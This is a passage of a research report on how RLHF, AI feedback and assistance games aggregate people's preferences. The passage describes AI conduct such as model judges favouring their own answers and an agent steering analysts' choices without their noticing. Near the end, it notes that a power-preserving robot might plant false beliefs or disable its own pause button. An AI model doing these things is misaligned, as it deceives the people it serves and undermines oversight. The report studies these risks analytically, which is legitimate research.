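Chakraborty and colleagues prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward. They consider a group of raters and compare two models, one trained on everybody's comparisons and one trained only on the group's. The alignment gap is how much better the second model scores on the group's own reward, after subtracting the penalty. The theorem puts a lower limit on this gap. The limit rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive, and it falls as β rises. The proof assumes unlimited data and rewards that are weighted sums of bounded features.

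The first step of the proof is easiest to see with two groups. Suppose 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority prefer A, and the minority is a quarter of the raters (η = 0.25). Pooling the comparisons gives 72.5% for A. This is 52.5 points above the minority's figure, or 1 − η = 0.75 times the 70-point gap between the groups. Probabilities that far apart require different rewards, so a model optimised for the pooled reward falls measurably short of the best possible result under the minority's reward. This last step squares the difference in rewards, but the corresponding term in the theorem's bound appears only to the first power, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its exact size.

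"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. When two groups want different things, no single compromise can be ideal for both. The theorem doesn't show that another model would be better for everybody.

The experiments come closer to showing that. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews, with 80% of simulated raters preferring positive reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews. Each group cared little about what the other wanted, so short positive reviews would have suited both. A single reward could have favoured such reviews, so the theorem doesn't explain this failure.

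They also trained reward models on comparisons from 60 users simulated by GPT-4, and varied the sizes of two groups. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted a group's choice.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even a two-to-one majority made the reward model slightly worse than a coin toss for the minority. In another test on the same two groups, the researchers trained separate rewards and optimised for whichever group was doing worse. By the minority's standard, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 60.0% of the time, up from 45.1% with a single reward at 10:1. By the majority's standard, the rate rose from 55.1% to 57.5%. If both groups really did better, the single-reward model was Pareto-inferior,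 but the test used only 50 prompts, so the majority's small gain could be chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar mixture in comparisons by human raters. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness judgements did so 52.4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. The combined training data didn't indicate which standard each rater had applied.

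### Can training reverse a preference that everyone shares?

In the examples so far, people disagree. Ge and colleagues prove that a reward model may also fail to reflect a judgement on which all raters agree, even when every rater has ranked every answer.

Their result applies when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In an example adapted from their construction, suppose the features are length and accuracy, measured relative to answer C.

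| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Sixty per cent of raters value length and accuracy equally, so they rank answer A first, B second and C last. The other 40% want short answers, don't care about accuracy, and rank the three in the opposite order. Every pair therefore splits 60 to 40, and the best fit puts B's reward halfway between A's and C's. Length alone can produce this spacing, because the answers have lengths of 2, 1 and 0. The fitted reward is about 0.27 per unit of length and nothing for accuracy.

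Everyone would prefer a version of C that is shorter by a tiny amount ε and more accurate by 2ε. The majority would gain more from the accuracy than they lose from the brevity, and the minority like the brevity. But the reward model would give this version a lower score than C because it is shorter.

The raters' direct comparison of the two versions doesn't correct this, because the versions are so similar that the penalty for ranking them wrongly is barely larger than the penalty for ranking them correctly, and changing the weights would worsen the fit for the other answers. To complete the proof, Ge and colleagues add near-copies of A and B and show that, when the differences are small enough, the fitted weights stay close to their original values. The theorem covers a broad class of convex loss functions, including the one used to fit the Bradley-Terry model.

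Such a reversal doesn't always affect what the trained model does. In the example, A still has the highest reward and is the majority's favourite, so choosing it is not Pareto-inferior. The reversal does harm when the model has to choose between the two versions of C.

The reversal disappears if the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. Suppose raters compare all pairs equally often and everyone prefers A to B. Each rater who prefers B to some third answer also prefers A to it, so A wins more comparisons overall and gets a higher score. But developers can't use such a model directly, because it can't score answers that nobody has compared. A reward model has to generalise from features, which restricts the rankings it can produce.

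In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether a more flexible model would be enough. They first consider polynomials, which can include squares and products of features. For degree d, they construct a counterexample with d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two thirds of the raters want more of feature x, and the rest want more of feature y. Most answers lie along lines on which y falls by two units whenever x rises by one. A reward of −x − y increases by one for each unit of x along these lines, so it ranks these answers as the majority does, even though it penalises both features. Hollender and Kraiczy position the answers so that no other polynomial of that degree fits as well. They then add an answer with slightly more of both x and y than an existing one. All the raters prefer the new answer,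 but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. For any fixed width of at least two units, the reversal can occur under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

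Any fixed model of these kinds fails for some set of answers and raters, but for any fixed set of answers, a flexible enough model avoids the problem. The theorems don't show how often reversals occur in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, a reversal gives the higher reward to an answer that is worse by every principle.

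Better comparison data can also remove the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy return to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and describe each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features. If these differences point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, training never reverses a unanimous preference, provided at least two raters have different preferences. This is because, if the fitted weights conflict with a change everyone wants, turning them towards that change improves the fit for every rater. Covering the directions evenly is not enough, because larger differences influence the fit more. Developers can rescale the differences to a common length fairly easily, but they may need to reweight the data or collect more to cover the directions evenly. Changing the fitting method can also help. Ge and colleagues give a rule that excludes every ranking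 that contradicts a unanimous preference, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm with fewer such violations than the usual method on synthetic and real data.

### Why the ranking never runs in a circle

A reward model gives each answer a number, as adding utilities does, so it ranks the answers even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. This holds if raters compare all pairs equally often, data are unlimited and the reward function is unrestricted.

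The condition for the best fit explains why. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number:

sum over b of P(a beats b, as predicted) = sum over b of P(a beats b, as observed).

The predicted total rises with r(a), so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example of what this can lead to, in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins although three of the five people put blue first.

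If green were not an option, blue would beat red by 60% to 40%, and a model that started with equal probability on each answer and was trained with β = 0.1 would answer "blue" about 98% of the time. With green included, the fitted reward for red exceeds the reward for blue by about 0.31, and the same training produces "red" about 95% of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue and nobody likes green best. So standard training, like the 0-to-1 scale, violates Arrow's requirement that the comparison between two options not depend on other options.

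Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the result as a defect, and by the standard of majority rule it is. But red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. If everyone's second choice is worth half as much as their first, and their last is worth nothing, red totals 3.5 and blue totals 3. A Borda count is therefore equivalent to adding utilities as if each person's preferences were evenly spaced across the menu. This is a guess about how strongly people feel, and it changes with the options on the menu.

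The guess can be badly wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the irrelevant information, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, and with β = 0.1, a chatbot that was equally likely to mention or omit the grant before training would afterward mention it about once in a million answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. The usual method does recover it in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average utility of each answer are independent and follow the same normal distribution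 for every answer.

When majorities form a cycle, as they did over the divided biscuits, the Borda count may produce a tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people in which each colour gets 3 points. They expect that randomness in training would give one colour a slightly higher reward, which would bias the model towards it even though no colour has more support. The trained model would then look consistent, which would hide the disagreement.

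These results describe an idealised version of RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays the point that, unlike an election with its short list of candidates, a language model can produce a vast range of related answers, and the model changes while raters are still judging it.

### Real preferences in four domains

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examined the effects of such training using people's actual choices. Each choice was between two options and concerned the allocation of kidneys, the distribution of donated food, a trolley problem (a dilemma about whose life to save), or answers by language models. From these choices, the researchers modelled each participant's preferences as a weighted sum of 5 to 20 features. They then calculated, rather than observed,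 how well each person would do under different ways of combining the preferences, compared with picking an option at random.

The researchers also had data from 2,387 people on answers by language models. Some of these people would be worse off under RLHF than under random choice, and the same was true under a policy that maximised total welfare and under one that followed a randomly chosen person. When the researchers required that nobody fall below a set level of welfare, average welfare dropped. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with the others'.

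A policy can harm some people without being a Pareto failure. The policy that maximises total welfare also harms some people, but as long as everyone has a positive weight, no other single policy could help someone without hurting someone else. Separate policies for different people could do this for language models' answers, because one user's answer need not resemble another's, but not for kidneys, since only one patient can receive a given kidney. In the trolley problems and the language-model data, people often wanted opposite things, while in the kidney and food data they differed mostly in how strongly they felt.

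Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, if the questions people face after training resemble those in training, RLHF has the same average effect on each person's welfare as answering every question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. Their trained model picks answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, which corresponds to β = 1 in the first example, where the model gives A 60% of the time. Stronger optimisation moves the model away from the random rater and towards whichever answer has the highest reward, which is how the first example reaches 98%.

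The difference affects whether raters have a reason to be honest. If raters choose consistently, none of them gains by lying when the model copies a random rater, but some may gain when it picks the answer with the highest Borda count. For example, the three people who prefer blue could falsely rank red last. Red's score would fall to 4 and green's would rise to 5, so blue would win with 6. Self-projection doesn't have this weakness, because the system uses only its own preferences and doesn't ask people for theirs.

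### Which faults carry over?

When a system makes a shared choice by projecting its own preferences onto people, the most serious Pareto failure comes from overlooking needs that they have and it lacks, as when it keeps an office at 12 degrees. RLHF mostly avoids this, provided the raters have the same needs as the users. Raters who have to work in the office would reject 12 degrees almost unanimously, so a system trained on their ratings would choose it only if its reward model were too restricted to represent their judgement.

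Self-projecting systems can also disagree about the same people, because each system has its own tastes. RLHF can produce the same kind of disagreement when developers choose different comparisons. If one developer asks the five people only about red and blue, and another also asks about green, their models will recommend different colours with equal confidence. Similarly, Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that developers whose raters have consistent preferences can still produce differently aligned models if they combine those preferences using different voting rules.

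| Fault of self-projection | Does RLHF have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system's tastes replace people's | In altered form | Raters determine the reward, but the penalty preserves some habits of the starting model |
| A shared choice is worse for everyone | In altered form | The cause is a restricted reward model or uneven data, not a need the system lacks |
| People get the same thing when each could have their own | Fully, unless the model takes account of who is asking | Each answer has one reward for all users |
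| Rankings run in a circle, as with the divided biscuits | Not at all | Every answer has a number, at the price of depending on the menu |
| Systems disagree about the same people | In altered form | The disagreement comes from the raters, comparisons and rules that developers choose |

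## Does projection return when raters or models judge on others' behalf?

Learning from human feedback estimates people's preferences from raters' comparisons of answers, but the rater is seldom the person who asked the question. Raters have to guess which answer that person would prefer, and they may rely on their own taste. Developers can also have a model compare the answers, and its rankings may then become the training data. Even when users compare answers themselves, they may already have adopted the model's preference. The arithmetic below is this report's own unless a source is named.

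### Raters who have to guess

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2022, is a well-documented early case. About 40 contractors supplied its training data, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The contractors who compared answers had to infer what a user wanted from the text the user had submitted. For borderline cases, their instructions relied on place-swapping projection, telling them to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task.

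The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That figure doesn't show how well they guessed, because raters with similar tastes can agree and all be wrong about the user.

How much harm a projecting rater does depends on what the prompt reveals. Suppose 60% of users and 60% of raters like detailed answers, the rest like brief ones, and every prompt shows which kind the user wants. In 40% of comparisons, the rater ignores this and marks the answer she would like herself. For users who want brief answers, 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the labels are then wrong. The other 76% are right, and with a majority of that size, a strongly optimised model will still give these users brief answers almost every time. But if the prompt doesn't show what the user wants, every label is a guess, and the trained model will give whichever kind of answer most raters guess.

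### What people impose on others

The closest human evidence comes from experiments on paternalism, or restricting people's choices for their own good. In *Projective Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2019) let some participants, called Choice Architects, restrict the options of others, called Choosers. The Architect saw three options and decided which ones the Chooser could choose from, keeping at least one. Each option combined a payment on the day of the experiment with another half a year later. A larger early payment meant a smaller total, so impatience was costly.

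The design rules out several innocent reasons for removing an option. Architects who only wanted to give advice could send a note or flag an option as inadvisable. Removing an option couldn't spare the Chooser temptation or effort, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available. The Architects' pay did not depend on his outcome. They still often removed the impatient options, and believed this helped him.

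An architect might reason from herself to the Chooser in either of two ways. Let higher numbers stand for more patient options. If she thinks u would be best for him but expects him to choose c, his mistake in her eyes is

m = u − c.

A choice architect can project her own mistakes onto the person she is choosing for, assuming that he falls short of his ideal by about as much as she falls short of hers. Or she can project her ideals, assuming that what is best for her is, or ought to be, best for him too. Suppose Dana always takes the early money. If she wishes she didn't and projects that mistake, she will stop Ben from taking it. If she thinks it is the better option and projects that ideal, she will leave it available to him. Impatient architects are therefore stricter than patient ones when they project their mistakes, and more lenient when they project their ideals.

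Ambuehl and colleagues found that more patient architects imposed more patience on others, as we would expect if they were projecting their own ideals. In a further test, both payments in each pair were delayed. Many economists think that people choose impatiently because immediate money tempts them, so an architect who wanted to prevent this mistake should intervene less when no payment is immediate. Architects were instead slightly more likely to intervene when both payments were delayed, even though they correctly predicted that Choosers would be more patient. They also chose more patiently for themselves. Outside the laboratory task, lighter drinkers gave more support to higher alcohol taxes.

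In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, projecting ideals copies one's reward function onto the other person, and projecting mistakes copies the faults in one's planner. Only the first is self-projection as defined here, and it also matters more for rating, because a rater picks an answer on the user's behalf rather than restricting a menu. In Ambuehl and colleagues' model, someone who must choose for another person needs to know only what is best for that person. An architect who projects ideals therefore picks according to what she would choose for herself, whereas projecting mistakes would leave her pick unrelated to her own choice.

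Some of these architects may have been overriding the Choosers instead of misjudging them. The definition of projected ideals covers both an architect who thinks the Chooser shares her preferences and one who thinks her preferences are right and his are wrong. The pattern was stronger among people who wrongly assumed that others choose as they do, which suggests misjudgment. But information about what Choosers actually chose did not weaken the link between architects' preferences and the restrictions they imposed, although it changed how strict the restrictions were. This suggests overriding, because an architect trying to give Choosers what they wanted would have relied less on her own preferences once she had that information.

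### When the person's preference is known

*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) qualifies these results. In its experiments, a Chooser decides between a sure amount of money and a lottery whose odds he knows only in part, though he can watch some draws first. Another participant, the architect, knows the odds and can either let him choose or impose one of the two options. Architects intervened more than 60% less often when Choosers had full knowledge, so most people's willingness to overrule a stranger depends on whether they think he knows what he is choosing.

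Grossmann's second, larger experiment told some architects which option the Chooser would prefer. They used this information when they decided what to impose, but they used their own preference to a similar extent. His model describes this with a weighted average. If U is 1 for the option the architect prefers and 0 for the other, and V does the same for the Chooser, the value she assigns to option z is

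W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z).

This has the form of partial projection, with φ as the projection weight. φ may also reflect self-interest or a wish to enforce a norm, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean a wrong guess about the Chooser.

The formula shows why it matters that a rater must pick an answer. Suppose the architect prefers option x, as do a share π of Choosers, and Choosers make no mistakes. Letting them choose is worth 1 − φ(1 − π) to her on average, and imposing x is worth φ + π(1 − φ). The difference is

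(1 − π)(1 − 2φ),

so she leaves them free whenever φ is below one half. A rater who compares two answers has no such option. With φ = 0.2, she picks the answer she likes as long as she thinks more than 37.5% of users want it. The architect with the same weight would have imposed nothing.

Projection also fails to explain some of what Grossmann's architects did. They imposed the sure amount in 79.6% of cases where they and the Chooser both preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases where both preferred that. Architect and Chooser agree in both situations, so a weighted average of their preferences can't produce the difference. Grossmann suggests that some options are uncontroversial to impose, perhaps because nobody will regret them. A rater might likewise favour a cautious answer that neither she nor the user would have chosen, though nobody in these experiments rated an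 AI system's answers.

The claim that raters project is therefore inferred from how people treat strangers in choices about money. Studies cited by Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that projection extends to professional work, since financial advisers steered clients towards what the advisers bought for themselves. But raters work from instructions, and clear ones may reduce projection. When the experimenters fixed what the Chooser was trying to achieve, so that architects could not disagree with his aims, far fewer architects intervened.

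### Models in place of raters

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human comparisons with a model's. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced an influential version that uses a short list of written principles.

In the first stage, a model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The developers then ask it to criticise its answer against one of the principles and rewrite it, and they train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and the developers record the probability it assigns to each answer being better. They then train a reward model on these probabilities instead of raters' choices. Bai and colleagues used the judge only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons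 for helpfulness.

A competent judge follows the principle when it clearly favours one answer. When it favours neither, only the judge's other dispositions can settle the label, so its own ranking of the answers can affect the result. One of the principles was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. To apply it, the judge has to use its own idea of such a person, much as a rater uses her own idea of the user.

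When the judge reasoned before answering, Bai and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because it was otherwise overconfident. But a label of 60% has the same effect as raters who split 60 to 40, and strong optimisation can still turn that weak preference into near certainty.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using the same model to write and judge answers. The model starts from examples that people wrote and rated. It then writes new prompts, gives several answers to each, and scores every answer out of five against a written rubric. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one, and the improved model repeats the process. No one else chooses between the answers, so a preference that the rubric doesn't exclude can grow stronger each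 round. Over three rounds, the model's agreement with human rankings rose slightly, but its answers more than doubled in length. The longer answers may have been better, or the model's preference for length may have reinforced itself, and the model's own scores aren't enough to tell which.

### Do model judges favour themselves?

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine model judges with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. The human scores were needed because a judge that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own answers higher scores than quality explained, and they also favoured answers by related models.

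In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations differently, using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with checkable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were more often correct. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer. Longer reasoning before judging reduced this bias.

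These results apply only indirectly to AI feedback. A judge might favour its own answers because it prefers their style or because they are its own, and studies that compare answers by different authors measure the two effects together. In constitutional AI and self-rewarding training, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so only the preference for a certain style would affect the labels.

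A judge's tendency to favour its own answers matters more directly when those answers are among the ones it is judging. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents write programs that call on AI models, they overwhelmingly choose themselves as the judge. This finding does not show how fairly they judge.

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that people write the principles and check the results. This reply is good when a principle has a clear implication. A written rule against helping someone build a weapon leaves little room for the judge's taste, and readers can inspect and dispute it, unlike a rater's private guess. The reply is weaker for the many comparisons in which both answers satisfy the principles. Those cases depend on the human checks, which help only if the checkers form their own judgement.

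### Analysts who took over an agent's choices

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how independent such people are. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for a statistical analysis. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study, the analysts had to judge whether an advisory programme for fictional farms worked and whether to expand or stop it.

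Each analyst made four choices of method before making a recommendation, each between two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and drop it if the evidence went against it.

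Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Without any influence the figure would be about 50%, because the coin toss is unrelated to the merits of the options. If some choices simply follow the agent and the rest are independent of it, the share that follow is the f that solves f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, which is 72%. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the rate for each choice:

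| Choice of method | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% |
| Weighting of the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | 82% |
| Which farms to include | 81% |

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. Mediafax reports that they changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced that 52% about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role.

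The agent had less effect on the final recommendation, by which point analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme, against 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (one-sided p = 0.037) but not in the study's main model (one-sided p = 0.069).

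The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences and studied one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both options were always defensible, so an analyst who followed a good argument did not necessarily make a worse choice. The trial also does not show that relying on an agent makes analysis worse overall. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 without one, although those 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average.

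### How far does this extend beyond method?

The analysts' choices were technical, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a choice closer to a personal preference. Some of its 572 participants served only as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some talked to one of the advisers, and some got no advice. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions.

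Real stakes don't always stop people from following bad suggestions, however. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI system. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising errors barely helped. People may have firmer views about their own generosity than about obscure facts or methods of analysis, and so have less reason to adopt a suggested view.

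An AI system's arguments also seem to influence people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI system's answers to moral dilemmas had little effect by themselves, but answers with reasoning changed people's judgements. Those who read the reasoning were also more satisfied with their own answers. The analysts in the trial likewise often adopted the agent's arguments along with its choice.

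### When the feedback confirms the projection

Suppose 80 of 100 visitors prefer coffee and 20 prefer tea. The office assistant likes tea, assumes all the visitors do too, and argues for it. If the visitors change their choices at the same rates as the analysts, 60% of the coffee drinkers switch, which adds 48 tea orders, and 6% of the tea drinkers switch, which leaves about 19. The assistant was right about 20 visitors at first, but it now records about 67 tea orders and can conclude that most people like tea.

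An assistant that favoured coffee would record about 87 coffee orders from the same visitors. Each assistant's data would support its own preference, and more visitors would only make the evidence look stronger. If developers trained the tea assistant on the orders it recorded, with even starting odds and a weak penalty (β = 0.1), it would recommend tea about 99.9% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to raters who discuss answers with a model before comparing them. Their explanations wouldn't reveal the model's influence, since most of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments without attribution, and asking raters about it might not help either. An experimenter can detect the influence only by knowing which way people leaned beforehand. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses this approach with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision to test whether talking to an AI system moves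 people further towards their first leaning or away from it.

The trial did not observe this confirmation of a wrong estimate. It is inferred from the switching rates, which may be far too high for drinks. If visitors were as unmoved as the donors, the assistant would record 20 tea orders and could discover its mistake. Visitors who switch may also come to like tea, which would make the assistant's estimate true, but only because the assistant changed the preferences it was supposed to estimate.

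Later feedback can help distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. Anthropic studied real conversations that could undermine people's agency and found that users tended to rate them favourably at the time, but poorly when the users appeared to have acted on what the model told them. A system that learns only from immediate ratings would count these conversations as successes.

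## What can a system do instead of projecting?

A system that doesn't know what Ben wants can learn from him as it goes, protect his ability to choose, carry out a policy that he and others have bargained over, or follow agreed standards for its job. These responses go further than shrinking estimates towards a population average or training personalised reward models, because they also change how the system acts while its estimate is poor. The calculations about drinks and visitors below are this report's own.

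### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. The assistant starts with a prior, a probability distribution over θ, and updates it by Bayes's rule each time the person acts. In the usual formulation, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows, both players know this prior.

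Suppose Ben wants either tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 to him and the wrong one 0. The assistant thinks he prefers coffee with probability q. If it doesn't ask, it orders the likelier drink and expects to achieve the larger of q and 1 − q. If it asks, the interruption costs Ben c but he certainly gets the right drink, so it expects 1 − c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

c < the smaller of q and 1 − q.

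With q = 0.8 and c = 0.05, asking raises the expected value from 0.8 to 0.95. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats this exchange as a signalling game, in which the assistant learns from the person's message about their taste and how reliably they choose. Ben has no reason to mislead an assistant whose only aim is to serve him, though in other signalling games the sender may gain by misleading the receiver.

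Now suppose the assistant bases its prior on its own taste and gives tea a probability of 0.97. Asking would prevent an expected loss of only 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for asking, so the assistant orders tea without asking. If 80% of visitors prefer coffee, ordering tea scores 0.2 on average, while asking would have scored 0.95. The assistant has applied the theory correctly but still orders what a self-projecting system would.

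The assistant can correct this mistake by asking Ben or by watching him. If it expects to serve him twice, his answer would prevent an expected loss of 0.06, so it asks. If people order the drink they prefer 90% of the time, seeing Ben order coffee once lowers the probability that he prefers tea from 0.97 to 0.78, and asking becomes worthwhile. But if the assistant's prior probability that he prefers tea is 1, no evidence can change it, which results in outcome projection. Evidence is also useless if the assistant believes that Ben orders at random. An assistance game therefore needs both a reasonable prior and a reasonable model of how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an assistant cannot get these from behaviour alone.

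*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the assistant is uncertain about which utility function a person has but assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent what people value. It adds that facts alone cannot settle the prior, because of the gap between "is" and "ought".

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in a version of the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible structures. A simulated person knew which house to build, and the assistant had to infer it from the person's actions. Working alone, the person completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions. Together, they completed 79.8%, and the person needed only 158 actions. A standard learning method did much worse because most of its early guesses lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing.

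Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. But the training and test houses came from the same dataset, so the simulated tests do not show how well an assistant would work if its prior were centred on the wrong kind of house.

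If the prior and the model of Ben are accurate, no other policy would serve him better on average. If there are several visitors with separate cups, the assistant can ask each of them. If they have to share a pot, asking may only reveal that they disagree, and the assistant still needs a rule for combining their preferences.

### Preserving people's options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals. They argue that preferences change and that nobody can identify them with certainty. The robot instead estimates V_h(g), the probability that person h would reach goal g if they pursued it, for many possible goals. It measures the person's power in bits:

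W_h = log₂ X_h, where X_h = the sum over all g of V_h(g)^ζ.

If the assistant orders tea for Ben, he can get only one drink, so X is 1 and his power is zero bits. If it hands him a menu with tea and coffee, X is 2 and his power is one bit. The assistant therefore hands him the menu, whatever its own taste. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results in total gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, the same as when the assistant orders tea for him.

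People make more mistakes when they have more options, so a longer menu is not always better. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six.

To combine several people's power, the robot tries to keep this sum small:

1/X_1 + 1/X_2 + … + 1/X_n.

A further adjustment discourages the robot from sacrificing power at one time for power at another. If Ben and Dana have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ben loses one of his, his term alone is 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many options Dana gains. The rule therefore protects a person's last choice between two things, but allows trade-offs between people who have plenty of options. If Ben has 20 options and loses one, the robot can make up for it by giving two more to somebody who has 20, or five more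 to somebody who has 40.

In the experiment, a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal in a small grid world. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It helped the person without guessing where they wanted to go. The experiment could not test how the robot balances different people's power because it included only one person.

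Heitzig and Potham also worked out what the objective would encourage in simple situations. The robot would ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example, where the person makes errors 10% of the time, it would ask twice. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that increased people's power overall, or disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

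Ignoring preferences can produce Pareto-inferior outcomes. Suppose the café can stock either coffee alone or both tea and water. The robot chooses tea and water because that offers more options, even though Ben and Dana both like coffee best.

The approach also requires value judgements about which goals and people count, and how much. If a menu lists five kinds of tea and one kind of coffee, a robot that counts each as a goal would give up the coffee to keep the teas. The result would be different if the designer counted "tea" as a single goal. Heitzig and Potham make people's power comparable by measuring it with probabilities between 0 and 1, but this counts reaching a trivial goal the same as reaching a vital one. Designers also have to choose how much to favour people with little power, and which social norms to build into the model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge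 that deciding who counts as human could become a problem.

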